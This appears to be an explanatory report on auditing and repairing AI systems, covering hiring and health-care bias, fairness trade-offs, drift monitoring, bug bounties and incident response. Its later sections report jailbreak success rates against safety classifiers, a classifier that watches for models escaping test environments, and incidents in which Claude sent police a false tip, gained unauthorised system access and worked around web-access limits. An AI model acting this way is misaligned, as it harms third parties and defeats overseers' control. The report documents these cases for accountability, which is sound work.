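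Departments give their reasons for automation in Canada's questionnaire early enough to change their minds. Affected people have a more direct reason to question whether to automate, because they may bear the errors while the organisation gets the savings. Neither method ensures that anyone will act on the answer. No score on the Canadian scale prohibits a system, and under the 2023 directive even a Level IV project could go ahead with Treasury Board approval.

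### Four faults in one hiring tool

Suppose a hospital group plans to use a language model to score applications for nursing jobs. An auditor runs the model on last year's applications and finds an impact ratio above 0.9 for every racial group and for both sexes, so it passes the four-fifths rule.

The staff who write the impact assessment notice that the twelve hospitals are the region's main employers and would all use the same score. One mistakenly low score could therefore force a nurse to move away to find work. The datasheet shows that nearly all the training examples came from nurses who qualified in one country, so the hospitals have little reason to trust the model's scores for nurses trained abroad. The red team finds that the model sometimes credits applicants with a licence that their applications do not mention.

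The hospitals also ask their own nurses, who explain that most wards have more vacancies than applicants. Good candidates go elsewhere because the hospitals take six weeks to reply. The hospitals could reply sooner without scoring applicants.

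## What can be done about a harm once it is found?

No single repair would fix all the faults in the hospital group's hiring tool. The hospitals could add records of nurses trained abroad to the training data, and check every licence in the model's output against the application. Neither step would help a nurse whom all twelve hospitals turn away because of one mistaken score.

The table lists the main repairs, from the most to the least far-reaching.

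| Repair | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Do not use the system | Reply to applicants sooner and drop the scores |
| Change what it predicts | Predict how well nurses do the job, not whom managers hired in the past |
| Change the data | Add records of nurses trained abroad |
| Change the model or its threshold | Lower the score an applicant needs for an interview |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Block any score that credits a licence missing from the application |
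| Restrict who may use it and for what | Try it at one hospital, only to decide which applications to read first |
| Add human review | Have a recruiter read every rejected application |

The repairs at the top remove a cause of harm, while those at the bottom catch some of its effects. The lower repairs rarely make up for a fault further up, though an organisation may be tempted to start with them because they are usually quicker and cheaper. For example, if a model predicts the wrong thing, a new threshold only changes how many people it selects on the wrong basis.

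### Not using the system

OECD's *The argument for holistic AI audits* treats mitigation as a stage of the audit. It suggests removing inputs associated with race or sex, adding constraints to the model, retraining it on a more balanced sample and improving the documentation. All of these measures are for a system that the organisation will keep using.

Withdrawing a system ends the harm it causes but brings back whatever the organisation did before. Suppose a child abuse screening tool wrongly flags 100 families, and caseworkers without the tool would wrongly investigate 150. If the caseworkers would also miss as many abused children as the tool does, withdrawing the tool does more harm than keeping it. An agency therefore has to measure the harm the alternative does too.

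An organisation can also withdraw part of a system. The hospitals could stop scoring nurses trained abroad and have recruiters read their applications until the hospitals have enough data to test the scores.

### Changing what the system predicts

A model learns to predict one recorded outcome, its target. Often nobody has recorded the outcome developers care about, so they choose a target that stands in for it. This can go wrong, as *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed for a widely used US health-care algorithm that predicted what patients would cost instead of how ill they would be.

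Hospitals used its scores to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex health problems extra nursing and more appointments. The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital, which automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

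The algorithm did not use race as an input, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found little wrong. The bias came from using cost as the target. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because they received less care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for this, including poor transport, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases.

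The 46.5% and 84% figures from this research come from different experiments, and neither measures what happened to patients after a repair. A third experiment tested new targets on the hospital's own data.

| Experiment | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated swap: replace healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin are equally ill | The hospital's patients | Black patients' share of those identified automatically rises from 17.7% to 46.5% |
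| Train new models on different targets | The hospital's patients | Black patients' share of the highest-risk group is 14.1% if the target is total cost and 26.7% if it is active chronic conditions |
| Use a target that combines health and cost | The manufacturer's records of 3.7 million patients | Black patients' excess chronic conditions, at the same score, fall from 48,772 to 7,758, or by 84% |

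The swap used illnesses doctors had already recorded, whereas a working model has to predict them. This may be one reason the share of Black patients rose much further in the swap than in the models with a new target. The researchers kept the same inputs and training process, so the 84% reduction is strong evidence that the target caused most of the measured bias. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to introduce an improved version later, so the paper could not report how many more patients got help.

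Predicting illness instead of cost made the model better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. The highest-risk patients chosen by the hospital's cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those chosen by the illness model. But the illness model's patients had 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the cost model's patients. Whether a hospital benefits from the change therefore depends on which patients it mainly wants to find.

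Developers may not need much data to compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that, in a test on the same health-cost problem, the records of 1,024 patients (3% of those available) were enough to identify the least biased target. If no better target exists, developers can reconsider the inputs, which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines for this algorithm. For example, adding the distance to the nearest clinic might help a model predict costs because people who live far away get less care, but this would also make the model a worse guide to need.

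### Changing the data

Sometimes the target is right but the records are unbalanced. The best repair is usually to collect more records of the people who are missing, because this gives the model new information. If that is impossible, developers can use reweighting, which changes how much each existing record counts during training.

The aim is to make the outcome independent of group membership in the weighted data. If the two were independent, the share of records with a given group and outcome would be P(group) × P(outcome), where P means the share of all records. Dividing this by the actual share gives the weight:

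weight = P(group) × P(outcome) ÷ P(group and outcome)

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 applicants. It hired 300 of the 600 applicants in group A and 100 of the 400 in group B. It therefore hired 40% of applicants overall, but 50% of group A and 25% of group B.

| Records | Number | Calculation | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Group A, hired | 300 | 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.3 | 0.8 | 240 |
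| Group A, not hired | 300 | 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 | 1.2 | 360 |
| Group B, hired | 100 | 0.4 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1 | 1.6 | 160 |
| Group B, not hired | 300 | 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 | 0.8 | 240 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 240 ÷ 600 in group A and 160 ÷ 400 in group B, or 40% in both. The groups keep their original sizes, and the records are unchanged.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the rates differed. If managers turned away good applicants from group B, the weights counteract their bias. But if the records describe a disease that really is more common in group A, the weights make the model underestimate group A's risk.

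Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a real difference of this kind. In one condition, a minority made up 20% of the population, and 13.5% of its members had the illness, compared with 10% of the majority. Reweighting cut the gap between the groups' false negative rates from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. About three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more sick people in the minority. The minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members.

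Reweighting harms the smaller group more because it pulls both groups towards the overall rate, which is closer to the larger group's. Likewise, in the employer's records, group A moves by 10 points and the smaller group B by 15. When the group with more illness was the majority, Ionescu and colleagues found only 20 extra missed cases per 10,000.

Reweighting never changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points in any of the six types of model tested, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. In one type, a decision tree, the gap in false negative rates for the minority grew from almost zero to 4.3 percentage points after reweighting.

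These simulations assumed that the records were accurate. If doctors screen some groups less often for postpartum depression, for example, the records undercount those groups' cases, and reweighting may only partly correct the error. A repaired system can also show unexpected bias in real use. Amsterdam reweighted the data for its welfare-fraud model, but a live pilot then showed bias in a different direction.

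### Changing the model or its threshold

Developers can also change the training process instead of the data, for example by penalising a model for treating groups differently. Or they can adjust the model's scores or thresholds after training. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared eight repair methods, including reweighting, on 44 prediction tasks such as forecasting income and credit risk.

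Gains for disadvantaged groups generally came with losses for advantaged groups. Depending on the method, the share of disadvantaged people who got a favourable result rose substantially in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while the share of advantaged people who got one fell substantially in 31.3% to 62.5%. Earlier studies of image and language models had found worse repairs, which narrowed the gap by lowering performance for advantaged groups without helping disadvantaged ones.

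Chen and colleagues then applied the best method only to the disadvantaged group. This kept the benefits for that group without harming the other. It raised the overall selection rate by an average of only one percentage point compared with applying the method to everyone, or about ten more people per 1,000. But an employer with a fixed number of jobs cannot select ten more people without rejecting ten others.

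The approach also requires treating people differently according to their group. The OECD's essay warns that changing scores based on protected characteristics is illegal under the US Civil Rights Act of 1991. It adds that an audit of outcomes would not detect this, because the adjusted results would look fair. An employer could therefore use illegal score adjustments to pass New York's bias audit.

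No single repair method works everywhere. *Understanding trade-offs in classifier bias with quality-diversity optimization* (2024) cites an earlier comparison of 17 methods, which improved fairness in about 46% of cases, worsened it in 25%, and significantly reduced accuracy in 66%. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that no approach was best on all of its datasets, and that ordinary training often did about as well as specialised methods. One simple technique, training on randomly altered copies of the images, improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets. Giving a model more to learn from can reduce the number of mistakes, whereas changing its decision threshold mostly changes who is affected by them.

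### Why a repair on one measure can worsen another

The formula in the earlier screening example links the common error measures, so changing one may force another to change. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) states the same link using precision, the share of flags that are correct. The base rate is the share of a group that has the condition. Other things being equal, the false positive rate rises with the base rate and falls as precision or the false negative rate rises.

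In that example, the tool's precision is 60% and its false negative rate is 25% in both groups. Its false positive rate is 12.5% in group A and 6.8% in group B, where fewer families have a child at risk. Suppose the agency wants to lower group A's false positive rate to 6.8%. If precision stays at 60%, the formula requires group A's false negative rate to rise to 59%. If the false negative rate stays at 25%, group A's precision has to rise to 73%, and a flagged family in group A would then be more likely to have a child at risk than a flagged family in group B.

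The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. Chouldechova reports that 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. Even if precision and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

The exact result is narrower than many summaries of it. When two groups have different base rates, a classifier that raises some false alarms and catches some true cases cannot equalise all three error measures. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for scores. They considered three conditions:

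- a score means the same probability in each group
- people who have the condition get the same average score in each group
- people who do not have it get the same average score in each group

All three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or if prediction is perfect.

Neither theorem implies that every improvement on one measure worsens the others. Suppose the agency retrains its tool with better information. The tool now finds 180 of the 200 children at risk in group A, with 40 false alarms, and 108 of the 120 in group B, with 24 false alarms.

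| Measure | Group A before | Group B before | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | 60% | 60% | 82% | 82% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 2.7% |

Every measure has improved for both groups, and the gap in false positive rates has shrunk from 5.7 to 2.3 points. The theorem only prevents the agency from closing that gap completely while the other two measures stay equal across the groups.

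How much this matters depends on how close to equality the groups have to be. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that developers seldom need exact equality. They found that if developers tolerate small differences, many possible models meet all three conditions at once, even when base rates differ moderately. With a tolerance of five points on each measure, the agency's old tool fails and its new one passes. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, developed an adjustment that improved several fairness measures at once with little loss of performance.

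These findings do not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who showed that as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. A tolerance also leaves some people worse off. In group A, a difference of 2.3 points means that about 18 families with no child at risk face an investigation they would not have faced at group B's rate. A person, rather than a formula, has to decide whether that is acceptable.

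### Safeguards on general-purpose models

A developer of a general-purpose model cannot choose one target and one threshold, because people use the model for many purposes. Developers start with safety training, using examples of acceptable answers and refusals or rewarding the responses that raters prefer. This changes the model itself, but the model may still give a harmful response to an unusual prompt.

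Many developers add classifiers, separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. An input classifier can stop a request for help with a weapon before the model answers it. An output classifier can interrupt the answer if the request looked harmless but the response is dangerous.

In 2025 Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported a test of both layers against advanced jailbreaks. With safety training alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded, and adding classifiers reduced this to 4.4%. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within about 16 attempts. Developers therefore also need to notice and block people who keep trying.

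Those classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and made the model refuse slightly more harmless questions. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a replacement that increases computation by only about 1%. It also reports that participants in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many questions, against the earlier system.

Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the new system with more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. No attack obtained answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's, though some attacks may have partly succeeded. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. These results are good evidence that filters can make serious misuse much harder while blocking few ordinary requests.

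A filter only checks for the harms its developers had in mind. One that blocks instructions for weapons will not detect that a case summary has confused two children with the same name. The child welfare agency would need its own check for that error, such as comparing every name and date of birth in the summary with the file.

Restricting access limits the harm from faults that nobody has found yet. Under staged access, a developer first gives a model to a small group, such as its own staff or vetted customers, and opens it to more people only if no serious problem appears. The developer may also permanently reserve the riskiest abilities for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

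For example, the agency's assistant might invent details in 1% of its summaries. If one office tries it on 500 files first, about five summaries will contain invented details, compared with 200 a year if all the offices used it. The trial helps only if someone checks the summaries before the other offices start using the assistant.

Staged access is harder to measure the effect of than a filter, because a developer cannot release the same model twice and compare the results. Staged access also delays people with good reasons to use the model, and it works only while the developer controls access. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer cannot take them back, and users can remove the filters and retrain the model to undo its refusals.

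### Human review

Organisations often promise that a person will make the final decision. This helps only if the person corrects the system's mistakes more often than they overrule its correct results. They may defer to the system's score because it looks objective or because they have no other information.

The health-care algorithm provides some evidence from real decisions. For patients who scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave doctors information from medical and insurance records and prompted them to consider the patients for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled with those other rules would have chosen.

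| How patients get a place | Black patients' share of places | Share of all active chronic conditions covered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual enrolment after doctors' review | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Those predicted to be sickest among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Those predicted to be sickest overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The researchers conclude that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, far less than a new target would have. Even this may overstate the correction, because the difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance, and the enrolled patients were no sicker than a random selection of patients with the same scores.

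This was not a controlled experiment, so it does not prove that the doctors deferred to the algorithm. Some patients were ineligible, for instance because they lived in a nursing home, and doctors may have known who was likely to benefit. No group of doctors chose patients without seeing the scores. An organisation can run a better test by showing the score to only some reviewers and by including cases where the score is known to be wrong. It should then count both the errors that reviewers correct and the correct scores they overrule.

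Reviewers also need to see cases the tool did not flag. If caseworkers read only the files of the 250 families in group A that the original screening tool flagged, they may clear some of the 100 with no child at risk, but they will never see the 50 families whose at-risk children the tool missed. Those 50 are among 750 unflagged families, so caseworkers who read 100 unflagged files at random would see about seven of them.

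Finally, reviewers need time to read a file and permission to disagree with the score. If managers demand a written explanation only when a caseworker overrules the tool, agreeing with it is easier.

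## Which methods catch problems after release?

An audit examines one version of a system, used on a particular group of people for a particular purpose, and all three can change soon afterwards. Suppose the child welfare agency's screening tool passes an audit in January. In March, schools start reporting every long absence to the agency, so the tool scores many families the agency would not have heard of before. In May, the vendor updates the model. By summer, managers are also using the scores to decide who gets help with childcare, a use nobody tested. Even if the January finding was correct, the agency can no longer rely on it.

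Vadlamani and colleagues point out that people also adapt to a system. Caseworkers who notice that a certain phrase in a file raises a family's score may start to use it more, or avoid it. No test before release could have included the resulting files, because the caseworkers wrote them in response to the system.

### Drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. It can make a tool less useful even if nobody changes it. The table continues the earlier screening example. In both periods the tool flags 75% of families with a child at risk and 12.5% of the others, but the schools' reports bring in many more families with no child at risk.

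| | January | After the schools' change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Families scored | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Families with a child at risk | 400 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 150 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 225 |
| All flags | 500 | 375 |
| Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 40% | 60% |

The tool distinguishes the two kinds of family as well as before, but most of its flags are now wrong. A manager who watched only the number of flags might see the fall from 500 to 375 as an improvement.

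The agency learns whether a flag was right only after an investigation, which may take weeks. It knows the flag rate at once, so a change in that rate makes a good first alarm. The rate also varies by chance, and a common way to allow for this is to set a normal range:

normal range = p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the usual flag rate and *n* is the number of families scored in each period. With a usual rate of 25% and 400 families a week, the range runs from 18.5% to 31.5%. Chance alone would take the rate outside this range about once every seven years. After the schools' change, the expected rate is 18.75%, so the alarm has slightly under a 50% chance of going off in any one week and just over a 90% chance of going off within four weeks. If the agency multiplied by 2 instead of 3, the chance of an alarm in the first week would be over 80%, but there would also be a false alarm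 about every five months.

This alarm would not go off for a fault that left the flag rate unchanged, such as an update that made the tool miss 50 more children at risk and wrongly flag 50 more families. To catch such a fault, the agency has to compare flags with the results of investigations and read a random sample of the files that the tool did not flag.

When the vendor announces an update, the agency can rerun its saved tests on the new version before any caseworker uses it. Without these tests, if the new model behind the agency's summary assistant invents details in 2% of case summaries instead of 1%, the agency would get 400 faulty summaries a year instead of 200.

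### What to measure, and who receives the alarm

The flag rate covers only one kind of problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into six categories. The report, written for NIST, draws on 87 publications and three workshops held in 2025. The alarms and recipients in the table are invented examples for the child welfare agency.

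| Category | What it measures | Possible alarm | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The flag rate leaves its normal range | Data team |
| Operations | Whether the service is consistent | Records reach the tool a day late | IT staff |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Caseworkers agree with nearly every score | Casework manager |
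| Security | Weakness to attack and misuse | One account opens hundreds of files | Security team |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | An investigation starts without the required approval | Legal officer |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Investigations pile up in one neighbourhood | Agency director |

To trace an alarm to its cause, the agency has to log the data behind each score, the model version, the caseworker's decision and the eventual outcome. Without the model version, staff could not tell whether the schools or the vendor's update had changed the flag rate. Leaving names out of the log does not fully protect privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can still help someone identify a user.

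Vadlamani and colleagues turn the six categories into six types of audit, which auditors could repeat while a system is in use. They caution that a single average can mislead when people use the same model for very different work, such as planning lessons and writing software. A model may become less reliable for teachers while its overall score barely changes.

Rao and colleagues also find no good benchmarks for how people and AI systems work together. The subject came up more often, relative to other subjects, in the NIST workshops than in the published literature, which they take as a possible sign of neglect. It matters for the screening tool because, if caseworkers accept every score, the tool's errors reach families unchecked even when the model has not drifted.

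An alarm also needs an owner who can stop the system. One workshop participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". For dangerous actions, part of the response can be automatic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for a model's attempts to escape its testing environment and for unexpected internet access. It alerts a person, but blocks the action and ends the task without waiting for them to respond. Automatic blocking works for harms recognisable in a single action, but drift becomes visible only over many decisions, so a person has to investigate it and choose a response.

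### Bounties and flaw disclosure

Outsiders notice flaws that an organisation does not think to measure, and a bounty programme pays them to report what they find. The organisation publishes which systems testers may examine, which flaws it wants to hear about and how much it pays. Testers send in their evidence, and staff try to reproduce each flaw, then pay according to its severity.

Twitter ran an early bounty for algorithmic bias in the summer of 2021. Its software automatically cropped photographs for previews, and the company's own researchers had found that it favoured white people over Black people and women over men. Twitter published the code and offered prizes of up to $3,500 for evidence of other harms. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, altered computer-generated faces and found that the software favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entrant, Roya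 Pakzad, found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. The company had concentrated on race and gender, so the bounty added evidence about age, weight and language. Twitter had already begun to phase out the automatic crop, so the bounty cannot be credited with fixing the problem.

Anthropic's later bounty for its jailbreak filters had a narrower target, and participants found one universal jailbreak. Reports are easier to judge when the target is narrow, but an open question like Twitter's is more likely to reveal a harm that nobody at the company had considered. Neither type of bounty would have exposed the disparities at pymetrics, because testers would have needed real applicants' records.

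Testers who find a flaw outside a bounty programme need a way to report it. In coordinated disclosure, a procedure from software security, the tester reports the flaw privately, the developer confirms it and prepares a repair, and the two publish the details after an agreed period. Buolamwini and Gebru followed much the same steps with Gender Shades.

This procedure is harder to apply to AI flaws. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) summarises a workshop at which Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher, described his own procedure as little more than writing a paper and putting it online. He said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that other companies build into their products. If he told only the developer, those companies might unknowingly keep using a faulty model, but telling all of them would make a leak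 more likely.

The developer may also deny that there is a flaw. Everyone can agree that a program has crashed, but a developer may regard a biased answer as acceptable, or object that nobody should use the model for that purpose. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face presented a scheme for such disputes, coordinated flaw disclosure. It has four main parts:

- an extended model card, which gives testers something definite to hold the developer to
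- automated verification of the reported flaw
- an adjudication process for disputed reports
- a scope that changes as people find new common uses for a model

The last part would deal with the agency's childcare scores. If the scope were fixed, the vendor could reject every report about them because it had sold the tool for screening.

Testers also need legal protection. A company's terms of use may forbid the tests that reveal a flaw, so a tester who reports one risks a lawsuit or a suspended account. Under a safe harbour, the company promises not to punish people who test in good faith and follow its rules. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told the workshop that existing protections cover security testing, and that laws should also explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and other harmful outputs. A company's promise protects testers less than a law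 would, because it does not bind prosecutors or other companies.

Stanford HAI also reports that Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, claims the company's work has made general-purpose models safer. HackerOne sells this service, and the summary gives no figures. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that secure development practices would have prevented about half of the vulnerabilities she had seen in AI systems. If she is right, many companies are relying on outsiders to find flaws they could have prevented during development.

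### From incident to repair

Bounty hunters look for possible harms. An incident report deals with a harm or near miss that has already happened, and the organisation that receives it has to stop the cause, repair the system, tell the people affected and leave a record for others. Until somebody stops the cause, the harm can recur:

harmful events before repair ≈ events per day × (days to detect + days to repair)

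Anthropic took 72 days to discover that one of its models had sent false information to the police. In 72 days, an assistant that produces 200 faulty summaries a year would produce about 40, compared with about four in a week.

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test of Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale. The test had the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police tip form. The model sent a tip through the form stating that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the site contained no description of a suspect.

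Anthropic had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or use accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but not to submit forms. An auditor who checked the model's actions against that list might therefore have passed the form submission. The checks before Haiku 4.5's release had not prevented the behaviour either, and a test on imitation websites would not have sent a false statement to a real police force.

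Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. Anthropic had been reviewing old test records since July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving tasks that seemed less risky until last. It found the tip on September 28 and shut down the test that day. It told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete.

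Detection accounted for most of the delay, but the last nine days are harder to defend. Anthropic knew enough on September 28 to stop the test, so it could have sent the police a short warning then and the details later. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which discourage companies from waiting until they understand everything.

Slow detection also left time for similar errors. Novaknown relays reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. If an alarm in July had led Anthropic to suspend every test that involved real forms, the agents might never have sent those 19.

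Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip along with cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, reached restricted data or got around limits on its web access. The company describes the real-world impact as minimal. None of Anthropic's own safeguards stopped the Philadelphia tip, and its impact was minimal only because the police system marked it as spam and no detective received it.

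Cutting off a system's access stops the harm while the developer works on slower repairs, such as retraining. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company is also changing how it trains its models, because it attributes most of these cases to "persistence", a tendency to work around a restriction instead of stopping. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that a developer who must correct a system already in use rarely has time to retrain it fully.

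### Searching old records

Anthropic had already learned that a search can easily miss an incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

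The company found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. The scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case, from January. Staff found that set in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator, so preparing for outside scrutiny exposed the gap before METR had read anything.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. A person spending one minute on each would need more than 75 working years to read those, so Anthropic had Claude review them. The search found the four known cases again and no others as severe.

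Finding all four known cases is some evidence that no comparable case remains, but four are too few to measure how much the search misses. A search that overlooked 30% of such cases would still have about a 24% chance of finding all four. Anthropic could get a better estimate by planting many artificial incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds. Vadlamani and colleagues raise the related question of who audits the auditor when one AI model checks another. The result also depends on what the search was for. Anthropic published the result on September 9, and by Novaknown's account the company found the police tip, a less severe kind of incident, less than three weeks later.

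### Sharing incident records

Other developers can learn from an incident only if they hear about it. Rao and colleagues list three public incident databases, from the OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but each has its own criteria, so an incident may appear in one and be missing from another. Researchers also complain that there is no central body to receive reports.

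A public record can expose the people and organisations in it. Anthropic left out the names of those affected and some technical details, partly because they asked and partly to avoid revealing weaknesses in their systems. This was reasonable, but it gives other developers less to learn from. A confidential version for regulators or other developers could include more detail.

Even a complete list of incidents would not show which system is the most dangerous, because ten incidents in 1,000 uses are far more worrying than ten in a million. In *Position*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop urge governments to connect incident records with data on how people use AI systems. Researchers could then compare incident rates, although a high rate could still mean that one company reports its failures more honestly than another.

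### Complaint and redress

The people a system harms are often the first to learn of the fault, but they can complain only if they know that the system played a part. The Philadelphia police could not have complained about Claude, because they had no indication that an AI model had written the tip. Job applicants who hear nothing from an employer often do not know that a system was involved either. An organisation therefore has to tell people when a system has contributed to a decision, and whom they can ask about it.

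The explanation of a decision has to be specific enough to dispute. Suppose a benefits office delays a mother's payment because its system recorded two missed appointments. If the office tells her only that her claim had a high risk score, she doesn't know what to dispute, but with the dates of the appointments she can show that she attended.

The reviewer who hears her case needs access to the original records and the power to reverse the decision. The office must then pay what it owes and correct the record, or the system may flag her again next month. If she lost her home while she waited, the late payment alone does not make up for the harm, so the office has to consider compensation.

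Whoever investigates a complaint should also look for other people affected by the same fault. If a software update deleted a week of attendance records, everyone with an appointment that week may have lost money, whether or not they complained. Handling each complaint separately would repay only those who had the time and confidence to complain.

For the same reason, complaints are a poor measure of how often a system fails. Suppose the office wrongly delays 100 claims from fluent English speakers and 100 from people who speak little English. If 40 people in the first group complain and 10 in the second, the system will appear to make four times as many errors against fluent speakers, even though it made the same number against each group. A low number of complaints may only mean that complaining is difficult, as it was for job applicants in New York.

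Complaints are more useful for deciding what an auditor should examine. For each complaint, the office can record the decision, the system version and the confirmed cause, then turn the case into a repeatable test. After the mother's complaint, the next auditor would delete attendance records from a set of sample claims and check whether the system still counts the appointments as missed. The auditor should also contact a random sample of people who never complained, with an interpreter where necessary, to find out how many the office wrongly made to wait.

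## How do organisations fit the methods together?

A complaint helps the next auditor only if somebody has the job of turning it into a test. Similarly, engineers need to know what a red team found, and the people who monitor the system need to know what the engineers fixed. To plan in advance how this information will be passed on, an organisation can start from the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, or from the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. It can divide the work among departments using the three lines model from corporate risk management.

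### The NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* dates from January 2023, and its use is voluntary. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the work into four functions, which the child welfare agency could apply to its screening tool like this:

- Govern: make the rules and assign the work. The agency lists its AI systems, makes its executives responsible for decisions about risk and plans how it would retire a system safely.
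- Map: work out what the system is for and whom it may affect. By the end, the agency should know enough to decide whether to go ahead at all.
- Measure: test the system before use and regularly afterwards.
- Manage: act on the results, for instance by repairing the tool, limiting its use or withdrawing it.

Impact assessment and consultation belong mostly to the map function, while red teaming, monitoring and most audits belong to measure. NIST wants regular assessments to involve independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. *Appendix A* adds that the people who verify and validate a system should ideally be different from those who test it. An auditor can also examine the govern function, for example by walking through an agency's offices, noting which AI tools the staff use and checking whether its inventory includes them.

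The NIST framework lists outcomes, and each organisation decides how far to pursue them. NIST expects an organisation to show that a tool's residual risk stays within its risk tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance. One agency could accept a tool that misses 10% of children at risk, another could accept one that misses 25%, and both could follow the framework. NIST also lets organisations apply only some of the categories. Customers therefore learn little from a vendor's claim to follow the framework unless the vendor also says which parts it applies and how much risk it accepts.

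One of the more useful items is a request that organisations document the risks they will not or cannot measure. Without that record, a reader of the test report may assume that a risk it doesn't mention is not a problem.

NIST is now replacing the framework. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) carries a notice that a White House plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 text has a whole category on workforce diversity and inclusion, so the removal changes more than wording. The notice does not mention the text's separate item on testing for fairness and bias. On December 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The draft keeps the four functions.

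### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its systems and their possible effects on people, choose controls, keep records and correct failures. Its top managers must review the management system regularly. The standard also requires internal audits, in which impartial auditors check at planned intervals whether the organisation meets the standard and follows its own rules.

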